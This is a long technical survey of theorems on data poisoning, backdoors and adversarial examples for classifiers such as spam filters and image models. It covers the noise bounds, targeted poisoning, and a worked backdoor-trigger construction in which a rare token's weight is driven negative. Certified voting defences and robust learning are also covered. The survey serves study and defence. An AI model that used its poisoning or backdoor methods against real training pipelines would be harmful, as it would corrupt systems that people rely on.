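Kearns and Li's limit on the noise is lower for learners that train on only one class, as many anomaly detectors do. Suppose one of t kinds of network event is an attack and each of the others is normal but rare, making up ε/(t − 1) of normal traffic. If the adversary adds the attack to the training data at the same rate as each of the others, all t kinds look equally normal and the detector can only guess which one to reject. A concept class of VC dimension d allows this construction with about d kinds of event, so the limit falls from about ε to roughly ε/d. With a target error of 10 per cent and d = 100, an adversary needs to control only about 0.1 per cent of the data. Training on examples of both classes removes this weakness.

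### An adversary who chooses what to replace

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) describes an adversary who sees the whole clean training set before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. An intruder who can edit a stored archive of mail has this power, but someone who can only send more mail does not.

Suppose the disputed newsletter now makes up 2η of the mail. The adversary uses its whole budget to relabel half of the copies. Half are then labelled "ham" and half "spam", whichever rule is correct, so a filter that always gives the newsletter the same label can be wrong on 2η of all mail. The malicious adversary cannot do this much damage because it cannot seek out and remove the correctly labelled copies. For a target error of 10 per cent, a learner can tolerate about 9.1 per cent malicious noise but only 5 per cent nasty noise.

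An adversary of this kind cannot push the learner's error above 2η if the learner picks the rule that best fits the corrupted data.

1. The true rule disagrees with the corrupted training set on at most ηn of its n examples, so the best-fitting rule also disagrees with at most ηn.
2. The clean training set differs from the corrupted one in at most ηn places, so the best-fitting rule makes at most 2ηn errors on the clean set.
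3. With enough examples, its error rate on new mail is close to its error rate on the clean set, and hence at most slightly above 2η.

Capacity matters only in the third step, where a class with a larger VC dimension needs more examples. It does not multiply the damage.

Blanc proves that randomness also helps here, lowering the best possible error from 2η to 1.5η, and to η if the learner knows the distribution of the unlabelled data. A clean sample of unlabelled mail tells the learner enough about that distribution, so an organisation that can't trust its labels may still gain from mail it knows to be genuine. Blanc also notes that the 2η limit depends on a single message making up a substantial share of the data. If no message is that common, a learner can turn the randomised rule into a deterministic one with nearly the same error.

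All these limits are for a learner with unlimited time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between the two adversaries can be much greater with realistic computing power. If a fast algorithm has to work for every distribution, tolerance of malicious noise carries over to nasty noise with an extra error of about η. But when the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, it can learn some tasks well with malicious noise at a given rate, while nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate keeps every fast algorithm below 51 per cent accuracy. The factor can be arbitrarily large, and the proof relies on a standard assumption from cryptography. These tasks are artificial, so the result does not establish such a gap for spam or images. It does show that testing a fast learner against random insertions does not,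 in general, guarantee that it will withstand someone who edits chosen records.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to corrupted data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, this share is practically zero, because a single large enough value can move the mean any distance. For the median it is 50 per cent, because the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted values as long as they are in the majority. The sphere detector described earlier relies on a mean, and only the rule against retraining on outlying points protects it.

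Corruption can still distort an estimator with a high breakdown point. Suppose an adversary controls 10 per cent of the data and makes all its values huge. The median moves to what was the 55.6th percentile of the honest data (0.5/0.9) if the replaced values were picked at random, and to the 60th if the adversary replaced the lowest values. The choice of which values to replace therefore matters for estimates, as it does for classifiers, even far below the breakdown point.

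A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the definition does not transfer exactly. The nearest equivalent is the share of adversary-controlled data at which the guarantee becomes empty. Both η/(1 − η) and 2η reach 100 per cent when that share is half.

### An adversary with one known target

So far the adversary has had to corrupt the data before anyone knows which messages the filter will face. An attacker who wants to block one particular email is in a better position. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, let the adversary see both the clean training set S and the test message x, and then replace up to ηn examples. They measure the learner's performance by

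P( some S′ within ηn replacements of S makes the learner misclassify x )

where the probability is over the random choice of training set and test message. If some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest value that any learner can guarantee is of order d·η. At 1 per cent corruption, ignoring constants, this is 10 per cent for a VC dimension of 10 and 100 per cent for a VC dimension of 100. Untargeted nasty noise at the same rate costs at most about 2 per cent in both cases.

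The proof uses d messages that the class can label in every possible way. One of them is very common, and each of the other d − 1 makes up η/2 of the mail. If η is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 training messages, each rare message occurs about 50 times and the adversary can alter 100 examples. The adversary can therefore overwrite the label on every copy of whichever rare message is the target. The other messages give no clue to the correct label, because the class allows either one, so the learner can do no better than guess.

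With d = 10, the rare messages make up 4.5 per cent of the mail, so guessing gives an error of about 2.3 per cent, averaged over the possible labels. With d = 100, they make up 49.5 per cent and the error is nearly 25 per cent. An untargeted adversary with the same training set has to allocate its 100 alterations in advance. It could relabel half of the copies of four rare messages, which makes the correct labels for 2 per cent of the mail uncertain and leaves the other rare messages correctly labelled. A targeted adversary can wait to see which of the 99 rare messages matters and use all 100 alterations on it, which is why the VC dimension multiplies the damage.

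The theorem's upper and lower bounds have very different constants. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a suitable learner's error is at most 42·d·η, and that for some distribution every learner's error is at least d·η/32 or 1 per cent, whichever is smaller. For d = 10 and 1 per cent corruption, the upper bound is 420 per cent, which guarantees nothing. It falls below 100 per cent only if the adversary controls less than about 0.24 per cent of the data. The theorem therefore shows how the error grows with capacity d and budget η, but is little help in estimating its size in a particular application.

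The bound is even less informative about a modern neural network, whose VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. With millions of parameters, d·η exceeds 1 for any realistic budget, so the upper bound is useless. The lower bound comes from a distribution designed to be difficult, so these results do not prove that an adversary can flip any prediction it likes. In that distribution, a learner is vulnerable on rare messages because it cannot generalise to them and must memorise each label separately. Photographs of cats, however, resemble one another, so a network can infer the label of one from many others, and an adversary would have to outweigh all of them.

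The assumption of a perfect rule is also unrealistic, since some emails are spam to one user and welcome to another. Hanneke and colleagues show that, without this assumption, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as the best rule in the class. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that randomised learners can do better. The error of the best randomised learners exceeds that of the best rule by about √(d·η), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on this in general. For d = 10, the excess is about 32 percentage points at 1 per cent corruption. At 0.01 per cent corruption it is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for d·η.

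The square root comes from messages that users mark as spam with probability p close to ½. A good filter must go from nearly always answering "ham" to nearly always answering "spam" as p rises from about ½ − √η to about ½ + √η. The adversary can shift the apparent value of p by η. Since the filter's answer has to change almost completely over a range of about 2√η, a shift of η somewhere in that range must change the probability of answering "spam" by about √η, and the adversary picks a message at that point.

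Chornomaz and colleagues' learner chooses a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training errors increase, so altering a few examples changes the odds only slightly. They also prove that keeping the random numbers secret doesn't improve the guarantee a learner can achieve in this setting. For any learner that relies on secrecy, there is another with the same guarantee against an adversary who sees the random numbers in advance.

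Collecting more data does not remove the danger if the adversary's share stays the same. For every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the extra error is of order √(d·η) at infinitely many training set sizes.

### Spare capacity and backdoors

The limits on untargeted noise offer no protection against backdoors, since they count errors on ordinary mail, where the trigger practically never occurs.

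*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analyses an attacker who adds a trigger to genuine spam, labels it as ham and inserts it into the training set. The message must still be spam with the trigger added. The learner then picks a rule with the fewest training errors from a class of rules. The paper defines the memorisation capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the class can label at will while still labelling ordinary data correctly with probability 1. This capacity lies between zero and the VC dimension. In this model, a backdoor is possible if and only if the class can memorise at least one set of triggered messages in this way.

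For example, a linear spam filter adds up the weights of the tokens in a message and blocks the message if the total is positive. Suppose that all spam scores between 1 and 20, and that the token "zqxj" never occurs in ordinary mail, so its weight doesn't affect how ordinary mail is scored. If the attacker's examples lead training to give "zqxj" a weight of −25, any spam with the token added scores between −24 and −5 and gets through.

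If ordinary data vary in only s independent directions out of d features, a linear rule has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. For example, a linear filter with 50,000 features whose ordinary mail varies in 40,000 directions can memorise at least 10,000 separate triggers. If d is large enough compared with s, and the rule separates spam from ham by a clear margin, the attacker can use a random direction without knowing which directions are free.

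The attack needs a number of poisoned examples of the order

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε(adv)

where ε(adv) is the share of triggered messages that may fail to get through and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in this formula. A fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, and its share of the training set can therefore be as small as one likes, a prediction that bears on later experiments with language models.

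This is the standard formula for how many examples a learner needs to generalise, applied to the attacker's data. Manoj and Blum's attacker relies on the filter learning from a limited number of triggered messages and recognising the trigger in new ones, so generalisation in this sense helps the attacker. But the attack also requires the filter to have enough capacity to learn the trigger in addition to its real task, and good generalisation on ordinary mail does not require that extra capacity.

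The capacity a learner has left over after learning the real task makes it vulnerable, and a large VC dimension does not guarantee that any is left. If ordinary data fill a solid convex region in all d dimensions, any change to a linear rule through the origin alters the labels of some ordinary data, so the memorisation capacity is zero however large d is. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the input is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and a rule may switch its answer a limited number of times. If the true rule switches 3 times and the class allows 11, the memorisation capacity is at least (11 − 3)/2 = 4, even though ordinary data cover the whole range.

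Manoj and Blum also describe a defence for a learner who knows the full set of possible triggers. The learner trains the model to give the right answer even when any of those triggers is present. If the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no rule can meet this requirement and fit both the poisoned and the clean data, so the learner can detect the attack from the high training error. In a small trial with handwritten digits, this error rose as they added more poisoned images. However, few real defenders have a list of all the possible triggers, and the computation can be intractable.

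Modern networks can often memorise random labels, which suggests they have ample capacity for backdoors. But the theorem assumes a learner that minimises training error over the whole class, and Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for simple classes. They leave open how well their defence detects backdoors in deep learning. Their attacker also controls only some of the data, whereas a dishonest supplier who trains the entire model can hide a backdoor far more thoroughly.

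### Guarantees from partitioning and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence that works with any kind of classifier and gives a guarantee for each individual prediction.

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k groups on the basis of its content alone.
2. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group, by a procedure that involves no chance.
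3. For a new message, all k classifiers vote and the majority decides.

Each example that an attacker inserts or deletes affects only one group and so changes at most one vote. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 classifiers vote "spam" and 300 vote "ham". Every vote that switches reduces the lead of 400 by 2, so 199 insertions leave a majority of 501 to 499. The general certificate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

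rounded down, less one if an exact tie would go to the runner-up. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may change two votes. The attacker can know the training set, the hash function and the test message, and the certificate still holds. However, it guarantees only that poisoning has not changed the answer, which may have been wrong to begin with.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The results differ because each classifier trains on so little data. Even a unanimous vote of k classifiers certifies at most k/2 insertions, so certifying more than 500 requires more than 1,000 classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which leaves fewer than 60 for each. So few images can be enough to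 recognise a digit, but not nearly enough to tell cats from dogs in photographs.

The loss of accuracy is easiest to calculate for a class with a known VC dimension, d. Hanneke and colleagues use a learner whose expected error after m clean examples is at most d/(m + 1). For d = 10, this bound is about 0.02 per cent with 60,000 examples and 16 per cent with 60. Voting can cancel out some individual errors, but not those that most of the classifiers share. A defender who wants a larger certificate must use more groups and accept weaker classifiers. If only the labels may have been corrupted, the loss can be smaller, because in Levine and Feizi's second version every classifier also trains on all the images without their labels.

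Hanneke and colleagues' upper bound of 42·d·η comes from the same method. They divide the n examples into about 7ηn groups of roughly 1/(7η) examples each and train a classifier on each group. The adversary can reach ηn groups, which is one vote in seven, or at most one in six after rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would have been wrong on clean data, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is still right. The probability that a sixth or more would have been wrong on clean data is at most 6 times the error rate of a single classifier, which is at most 7·d·η, so the bound is 42·d·η. At 1 per cent corruption, each classifier would train on only about 14 examples, which explains why the guarantee is so weak there.

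To get more from the same data, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several classifiers, in a pattern that still limits how many votes one poisoned example can change. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes m clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Nobody has proved this in general, but if it is correct, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

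*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the classifiers if no training data were poisoned. Language models are a harder case, because there is no obvious way to take a majority vote on free text, and running hundreds of models for every answer would be expensive. The certificate also holds only up to a set number of poisoned examples, however little effort they take to produce, so an attacker who can publish thousands of web pages cheaply would easily exceed a certificate for 500 insertions.

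## Theorems on adversaries who alter the inputs of a trained model

Suppose now that the training data are clean, and that the adversary alters the messages that reach the trained filter. Like the theorems on poisoning, most theorems about this adversary assume it has full knowledge and unlimited computing time. It is limited only by a budget, which lets it replace an input x with any x′ in a permitted set U(x), such as the norm ball around x.

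### What counts as a successful attack

Write h for the learned rule and c for the true one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of robust risk in the literature. Each is the probability that a random input x has some x′ within the budget for which

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- corrupted input: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- true error: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

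The formula for robust risk given earlier is the corrupted-input version, because it compares the answer on x′ with the original label. If the rule classifies a photograph correctly and the alteration is too small to change what the photograph shows, all three versions agree. They disagree when an alteration changes the correct label.

Suppose a message is spam if and only if it contains four particular words, and the filter has learned this rule. An adversary who can make up to four changes can turn any ham into spam by adding the missing words, or any spam into ham by deleting one. The filter still classifies every message correctly, so its true-error risk is zero. Under the other two versions, each of these changes counts as a successful attack, so the risk is 100 per cent. This is why some theorems about a conflict between accuracy and robustness rely on the corrupted-input version.

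The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose each word occurs in half of all messages, independently of the others, and the filter has learned to require 40 words, the right four and 36 irrelevant ones. It blocks almost nothing, so it misses nearly all the spam, which makes up one message in 16. An adversary has to add about 20 missing words on average to change the filter's answer, so the filter looks robust under the prediction-change version, and the corrupted-input version gives nearly the same figure. But under the true-error version, two changes on average are enough to produce spam that the filter misses. Diochnos and colleagues found this pattern in a classic algorithm, FIND-S, which starts by requiring every word and drops a word only when a spam example lacks it. They recommend the true-error version because it is the only one that always requires the filter to be wrong about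 the message it receives. The others are easier to measure, since nobody has to label the altered messages.

### Concentration of measure

In high-dimensional spaces, a set of inputs with small probability can still lie close to almost every input. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and it means that a low error rate may offer little protection against an adversary who makes small changes to inputs.

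The arithmetic is simplest when each of the n numbers in an input is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a rule is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. A theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the errors are farthest from everything else if they all lie beyond a flat boundary, for example where the first number exceeds 2.33. Half of all inputs have a first number above 0, so a change of at most 2.33 takes them into the errors. For an error rate μ, the share of inputs within distance ε of an error is at least

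Φ( ε − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a distance of 2.33 covers half of all inputs and a distance of 4.65 covers 99 per cent.

The dimension n does not appear in this formula, but a typical input has length √n. A colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical point in that many dimensions has a length of about 55, so a change of 2.33 is about 4 per cent of its length. Better accuracy raises the limit on the median distance only slowly. If the rule is wrong on one input in a billion, the limit rises from 2.33 to 6.0.

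In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial examples on artificial data. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere it is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million others. But when they started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along its surface, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

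Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, which is the Gaussian result rescaled to a sphere of radius 1. For an error rate μ of one in ten million, this is about 0.23. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit, so on this task rearranging the errors can increase the distance only slightly, and designers have to reduce the error rate to increase it further.

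A network with a simpler design, better suited to spheres, learned to tell the inner sphere from the outer one perfectly from 50 million points. When trained on only a million, it again passed a test on 20 million points without an error, but its decision boundary was wrong in most directions and an attacker could still find errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses the distances between points to get close to perfect results with a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere, and a small alteration does not hide the difference. On this task, a model that generalises better is less vulnerable to attack.

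Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar limit for inputs made of n random bits. An adversary can raise the true-error risk from 1 to 50 per cent by changing about 1.17·√n bits, and to 99 per cent by changing twice as many. For 10,000 bits, that means changing about 117 and 234 bits. The hardest rule to attack is one that errs only on inputs with unusually many ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the top 1 per cent of inputs begins 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17·√n, above the average.

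*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space, where almost all points lie close to every set with at least half of the probability. Suppose the errors have probability μ, and more than 1 − μ of all points lie within distance b of every such set.

1. Consider the points that are farther than b from every error. If they made up half of the probability, more than 1 − μ of all points would lie within b of them. Some of those would have to be errors, which is a contradiction. More than half of all points therefore lie within b of an error.
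2. Those points now contain at least half of the probability, so almost all points lie within b of them, and hence within 2b of an error.

This covers every distribution in which the n components of an input are independent, and the adversary then needs to change only on the order of √n of them. The proof shows only that a suitable change exists, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives a way to find one in polynomial time for such distributions.

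The same theorem also applies to poisoning, because a training set of m independent examples is itself a random point with m components. Suppose a deterministic learner would misclassify a particular email after training on a small share of the training sets it might have drawn, say 1 per cent. Then almost every training set is within about √m replacements of one that causes the mistake. With a million training emails, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the adversary has to replace about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. The adversary needs to see the whole training set first, but every replacement can have its correct label. A learner can resist this attack if its initial chance of misclassifying that email is far smaller, which voting among many separately trained classifiers can achieve.

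### Whether real data are concentrated

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly dependent, and photographs are not distributed like random points on a sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left open whether the distribution of images is concentrated.

How much depends on this is clear from a theorem by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. They consider images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of the class, where U = 1 means that it is spread evenly over all possible images. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or gives a different label to some image within distance ε, is at least

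1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, this is 99.97 per cent. But if the class uses only 99 per cent of the range of each of 3,072 pixel values, U is (1/0.99)³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, and the formula gives no guarantee. Even at ε = 10, there is no guarantee once the class uses less than about 81 per cent of each range. Photographs of one kind of object surely fill a much smaller part of the space than that.

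The formula is also weak for the most popular norm ball, which limits the change to each pixel. With a limit of 0.03 per pixel, it guarantees nothing even if the class is evenly spread. A tighter version helps only for classes that the classifier assigns to a small part of the space. The theorem uses the corrupted-input definition, so some of the images counted as adversarial may really belong to another class. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that vulnerability depends mainly on the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions.

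Gilmer and colleagues first checked the handwritten digits of MNIST. These images vary much more in some directions than in others, so a set at the far end of a high-variation direction can be a long way from most images. They constructed such a set, which contains 1 per cent of the images and lies 6.59 from a random image on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a network with a slightly higher error rate to have errors about five times as far away.

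Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for estimating how much concentration limits robustness on a given dataset. It searches for a set of images that has a given probability and as few other images near it as possible. If nearly all images were close to even this set, no classifier with that probability of error could be robust. On several image benchmarks, the estimated limit on robustness was far above what the best trained models achieved, so concentration could explain only a small part of their vulnerability.

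The search was heuristic, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) questions whether its estimates were close to the true limits. The paper replaces it with a more accurate search that considers only half spaces, each made up of all the points on one side of a flat boundary. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the better estimates strengthened the original conclusion.

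These methods still have a weakness, because they treat any set of images as a possible set of errors. Gilmer and colleagues' set of digits does not match the errors of any trained model, and a learner may be unable to produce a classifier that fails only on those digits. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* argues that a realistic limit has to take the labels into account. The measurements make it unlikely that geometry alone rules out robust image classifiers, but they do not show that a learner can find one.

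### Learning a robust rule from clean data

In ordinary PAC learning, a class with finite VC dimension can be learned by choosing the rule with the fewest training errors. Robust PAC learning replaces risk with robust risk, usually in the corrupted-input version, so the learned rule's robust risk must, with high probability, be within ε of the best in the class. The obvious strategy is to choose the rule that the adversary can make misclassify the fewest training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this strategy can fail however much data there is, even if the VC dimension is 1. They proved the same for every other proper learner, meaning one that must output a rule from its hypothesis class.

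To see why, suppose there are 300 messages, all spam, of which only 200 ever occur in the mail, equally often. Every rule in the class classifies all 300 correctly when they are unaltered. But for each rule, there are 100 messages that the adversary can alter so that the rule lets them through. The class has one rule for every choice of 100 messages. No two rules let through the same altered copy, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. One rule is vulnerable only on the 100 messages that never occur, so it is perfectly robust on the mail that does.

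The learner sees 100 training examples. It knows where each rule's blind spots are, but it cannot tell which of the 200 or more messages missing from its data occur in the mail. Whatever rule it chooses, on average at least 50 of the rule's 100 blind spots fall on messages that do occur, which gives a robust error of at least 25 per cent. More training data would solve this example, but the larger training set would still be too small for a larger class of the same kind. Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such classes into one for which no amount of data is enough.

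The solution is to call everything spam. That rule is not in the class, but an improper learner may use it. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every class of finite VC dimension and every U, some improper learner succeeds. When the class contains a perfectly robust rule, their learner works as follows.

1. It takes small groups of training examples and, for each group, finds a rule in the class that is right on every permitted alteration of those examples.
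2. It combines these rules by boosting, a technique that gives more weight to the cases that earlier rules got wrong. It continues until at least five-ninths of the rules are right on every permitted alteration of every training example.
3. It thins out the collection and lets the remaining rules vote. The majority is still right on every alteration.

The final rule depends on only a few of the training examples, and a rule that compresses its data this way must do well on new examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs about d·d\*/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension and d\* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of rules and inputs. For linear rules, d\* is comparable to d, but for other classes it can be almost as large as 2 to the power d + 1. With d = 10, and ignoring constants, the learner could need from about 100/ε to 20,000/ε examples.

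The adversary's budget does not appear in this formula, but it still affects how often the learner fails. The learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the most robust rule in its class, so if the budget is so large that every rule fails on half of the mail, the learner may fail on half as well. The learning algorithm also needs the threat model U in advance, and the guarantee does not hold if U is wrong.

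A finite VC dimension is not necessary for learning either. Suppose the class contains every possible rule and the adversary can turn any message into any other. The adversary can then make every rule fail on every message, except "always spam" and "always ham". If one of these two rules is perfect, a single example is enough to identify it, so learning is easy despite the infinite VC dimension.

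### How much more data robustness takes

These results cover the worst possible distribution. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated the cost of robustness for a specific one. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y·θ + noise

θ is an unknown vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ = k·d^(1/4), where k is a constant. When d is large, the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal, but a classifier can still infer the label by combining all the coordinates.

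One training example is enough for standard accuracy. The learner uses w = y·x as its weights and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum. If k is small enough, the error rate is at most 1 per cent.

Now let the adversary change each coordinate by up to ε. Dropping constant factors, the contest goes like this:

- On an unaltered input, the weighted sum favours the correct label by about d.
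- Weights from one example are mostly noise of size σ, so by pushing every coordinate the wrong way the adversary can shift the sum by about ε·d·σ.
- If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each weight falls to σ/√n, and the shift it allows falls to ε·d·σ/√n.

The learner succeeds when this shift is smaller than d, so it needs about ε²·σ² examples, or on the order of ε²·√d. With a hundred times as many coordinates, robust learning needs ten times as many examples, while standard learning still needs only one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d. With fewer examples than that lower bound, the robust error is close to 50 per cent. The proof uses one fixed alteration for each class, so the adversary does not need to know the classifier.

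The gap depends on the kind of data as well as on the adversary. In a second model, every coordinate is either −1 or +1 and matches its class only slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for standard learning, and linear rules need far more for robust learning. But if the learner first rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, one example is enough for robust learning too. Pixels in MNIST digits are mostly black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding step made networks robust with much less data.

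A network trained on altered images from CIFAR-10, which has no such shortcut, classified practically all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 87 per cent.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, reach a different conclusion from theory, that standard and robust generalisation have nearly the same complexity. They base this on an upper bound they prove on the gap between robust training error and robust test error for deep networks, which nearly matches the best comparable bound for standard learning.

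Robust and standard learning can have equal upper bounds on the number of examples they need and still need different numbers, because either bound may be far above the truth. For linear rules, the simplest bound of this kind is about (B/γ)² examples, where B is the length of an input and γ is the margin by which the rule gets it right. In the Gaussian model, B is about σ·√d and γ is about √d, so the bound gives a number of the order of √d with or without an adversary. That is about right for robust learning with a fixed ε, but standard learning needs only one example. Xiao and colleagues' result removes a reason to think that robust training of large networks must generalise badly, but it is compatible with the gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved.

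### A budget beyond which learning fails

For some tasks, theorists can say how large an adversary's budget a learner can tolerate. An earlier example was the rule that a message is spam if it contains all of k particular words, where n words could occur and each appears in half of all messages. Pascale Gourdeau and colleagues found that rules of this type are robustly learnable from a reasonable amount of data if the adversary may change about log n words, but not if it may change more.

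The reason is that messages hardly ever satisfy a long rule. If k is 40, about one message in a trillion is spam, so practically every training set contains only ham, and the learner can't tell which 40 words matter. This doesn't hurt standard accuracy, since a filter that always answers "ham" is almost never wrong. But a typical message already contains 20 of the 40 words, so an adversary with 20 changes can turn about half of all messages into spam. Whatever filter the learner chooses, some choice of the 40 words will make it badly wrong about these messages.

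To withstand a budget of r changes, the learner therefore needs enough data to include spam under a rule with 2r words, which takes about 4ʳ examples. If r is log₂ n, this is n², or a million examples for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Doubling r from about 10 to 20 raises this to about a trillion. With a small budget, long rules are harmless because the adversary can rarely supply all the missing words, and short rules produce enough spam to learn from.

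This does not contradict the theorem that finite VC dimension suffices, because that theorem uses the corrupted-input definition, while the log n limit applies to true errors. Under the corrupted-input definition, a filter that always answers "ham" is almost perfect in the 40-word example, since nearly every original message was ham. Whether robust learning is possible can depend on whether the designer wants the correct label for the message the user sent or for the one that arrived.

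Gourdeau and colleagues also studied whether a learner can tolerate a larger budget if it may ask questions. The learner gains little here by asking for the correct labels of slightly altered training messages, because a typical message lacks 20 of the 40 words and nearly everything within ten changes of it is also ham. It gains much more from a teacher who searches the adversary's whole range and returns an altered message that the current filter gets wrong. The learner can start by requiring all n words, as FIND-S does. Each piece of missed spam that the teacher returns lacks at least one word that the filter wrongly requires. The learner then drops that requirement, so it needs at most n corrections. However, the teacher has to find an error whenever one exists within the budget and know the message's correct label.

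## Theorems on the trade-off between accuracy, model size and robustness

Even when a learner can find a robust rule, that rule may make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than the best ordinary rule, or it may need a larger model. Theorists disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is avoidable, largely because they make different assumptions about the data.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Papernot and colleagues observe that nobody can manipulate a classifier that is correct on every possible input. Adversarial examples are errors, so in their view accuracy and robustness are not opposites. They attribute these errors to hypothesis classes that are too simple to be correct everywhere.

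Their theorem assumes so much data that the learner finds the best rule in its class, h\*. An adversary is present with probability q and, when present, replaces the ordinary distribution of inputs with one of its own choosing. Write r for the risk on ordinary inputs and r′ for the risk on the adversary's. An attack is "α-effective" if even the class's best rule for the adversary's inputs has a risk of r(h\*) + α on them. This definition leaves out attacks that the defender could defeat by retraining on the adversary's inputs. Every rule h in the class then satisfies

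(1 − q)·r(h) + q·r′(h) ≥ (1 − q)·r(h\*) + q·(r(h\*) + α) = r(h\*) + q·α

If h\* has an error rate of 2 per cent, α is 30 percentage points and the adversary is present one time in ten, the overall error rate is at least 5 per cent. Choosing at random among several rules does not help, and neither does more data.

If a richer hypothesis class lowers the smallest achievable risk by β, a second theorem guarantees a rule with a risk below r(h\*) + q·α − β. (The formal definition requires this reduction on every distribution, which is impossible wherever the simpler class already makes no errors.) The guarantee holds only if the adversary keeps using an attack designed for the simpler class. If an attack is effective against the richer class, the first theorem applies again. A richer class also needs more data to avoid overfitting, so a designer with a fixed dataset has to find the best capacity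 by experiment.

The first theorem follows largely from its definition of an effective attack. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist and set no budget for the adversary, so the theorem does not establish that any particular system is vulnerable. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) also treats robust accuracy as ordinary accuracy on a second distribution. It points out that the classical no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that every model does badly on some distribution but does not show how to construct that distribution. Quantifying the trade-off requires a specific distribution and a specific adversary budget.

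### Accurate but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals η·y plus standard normal noise.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A rule that averages the weak features is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

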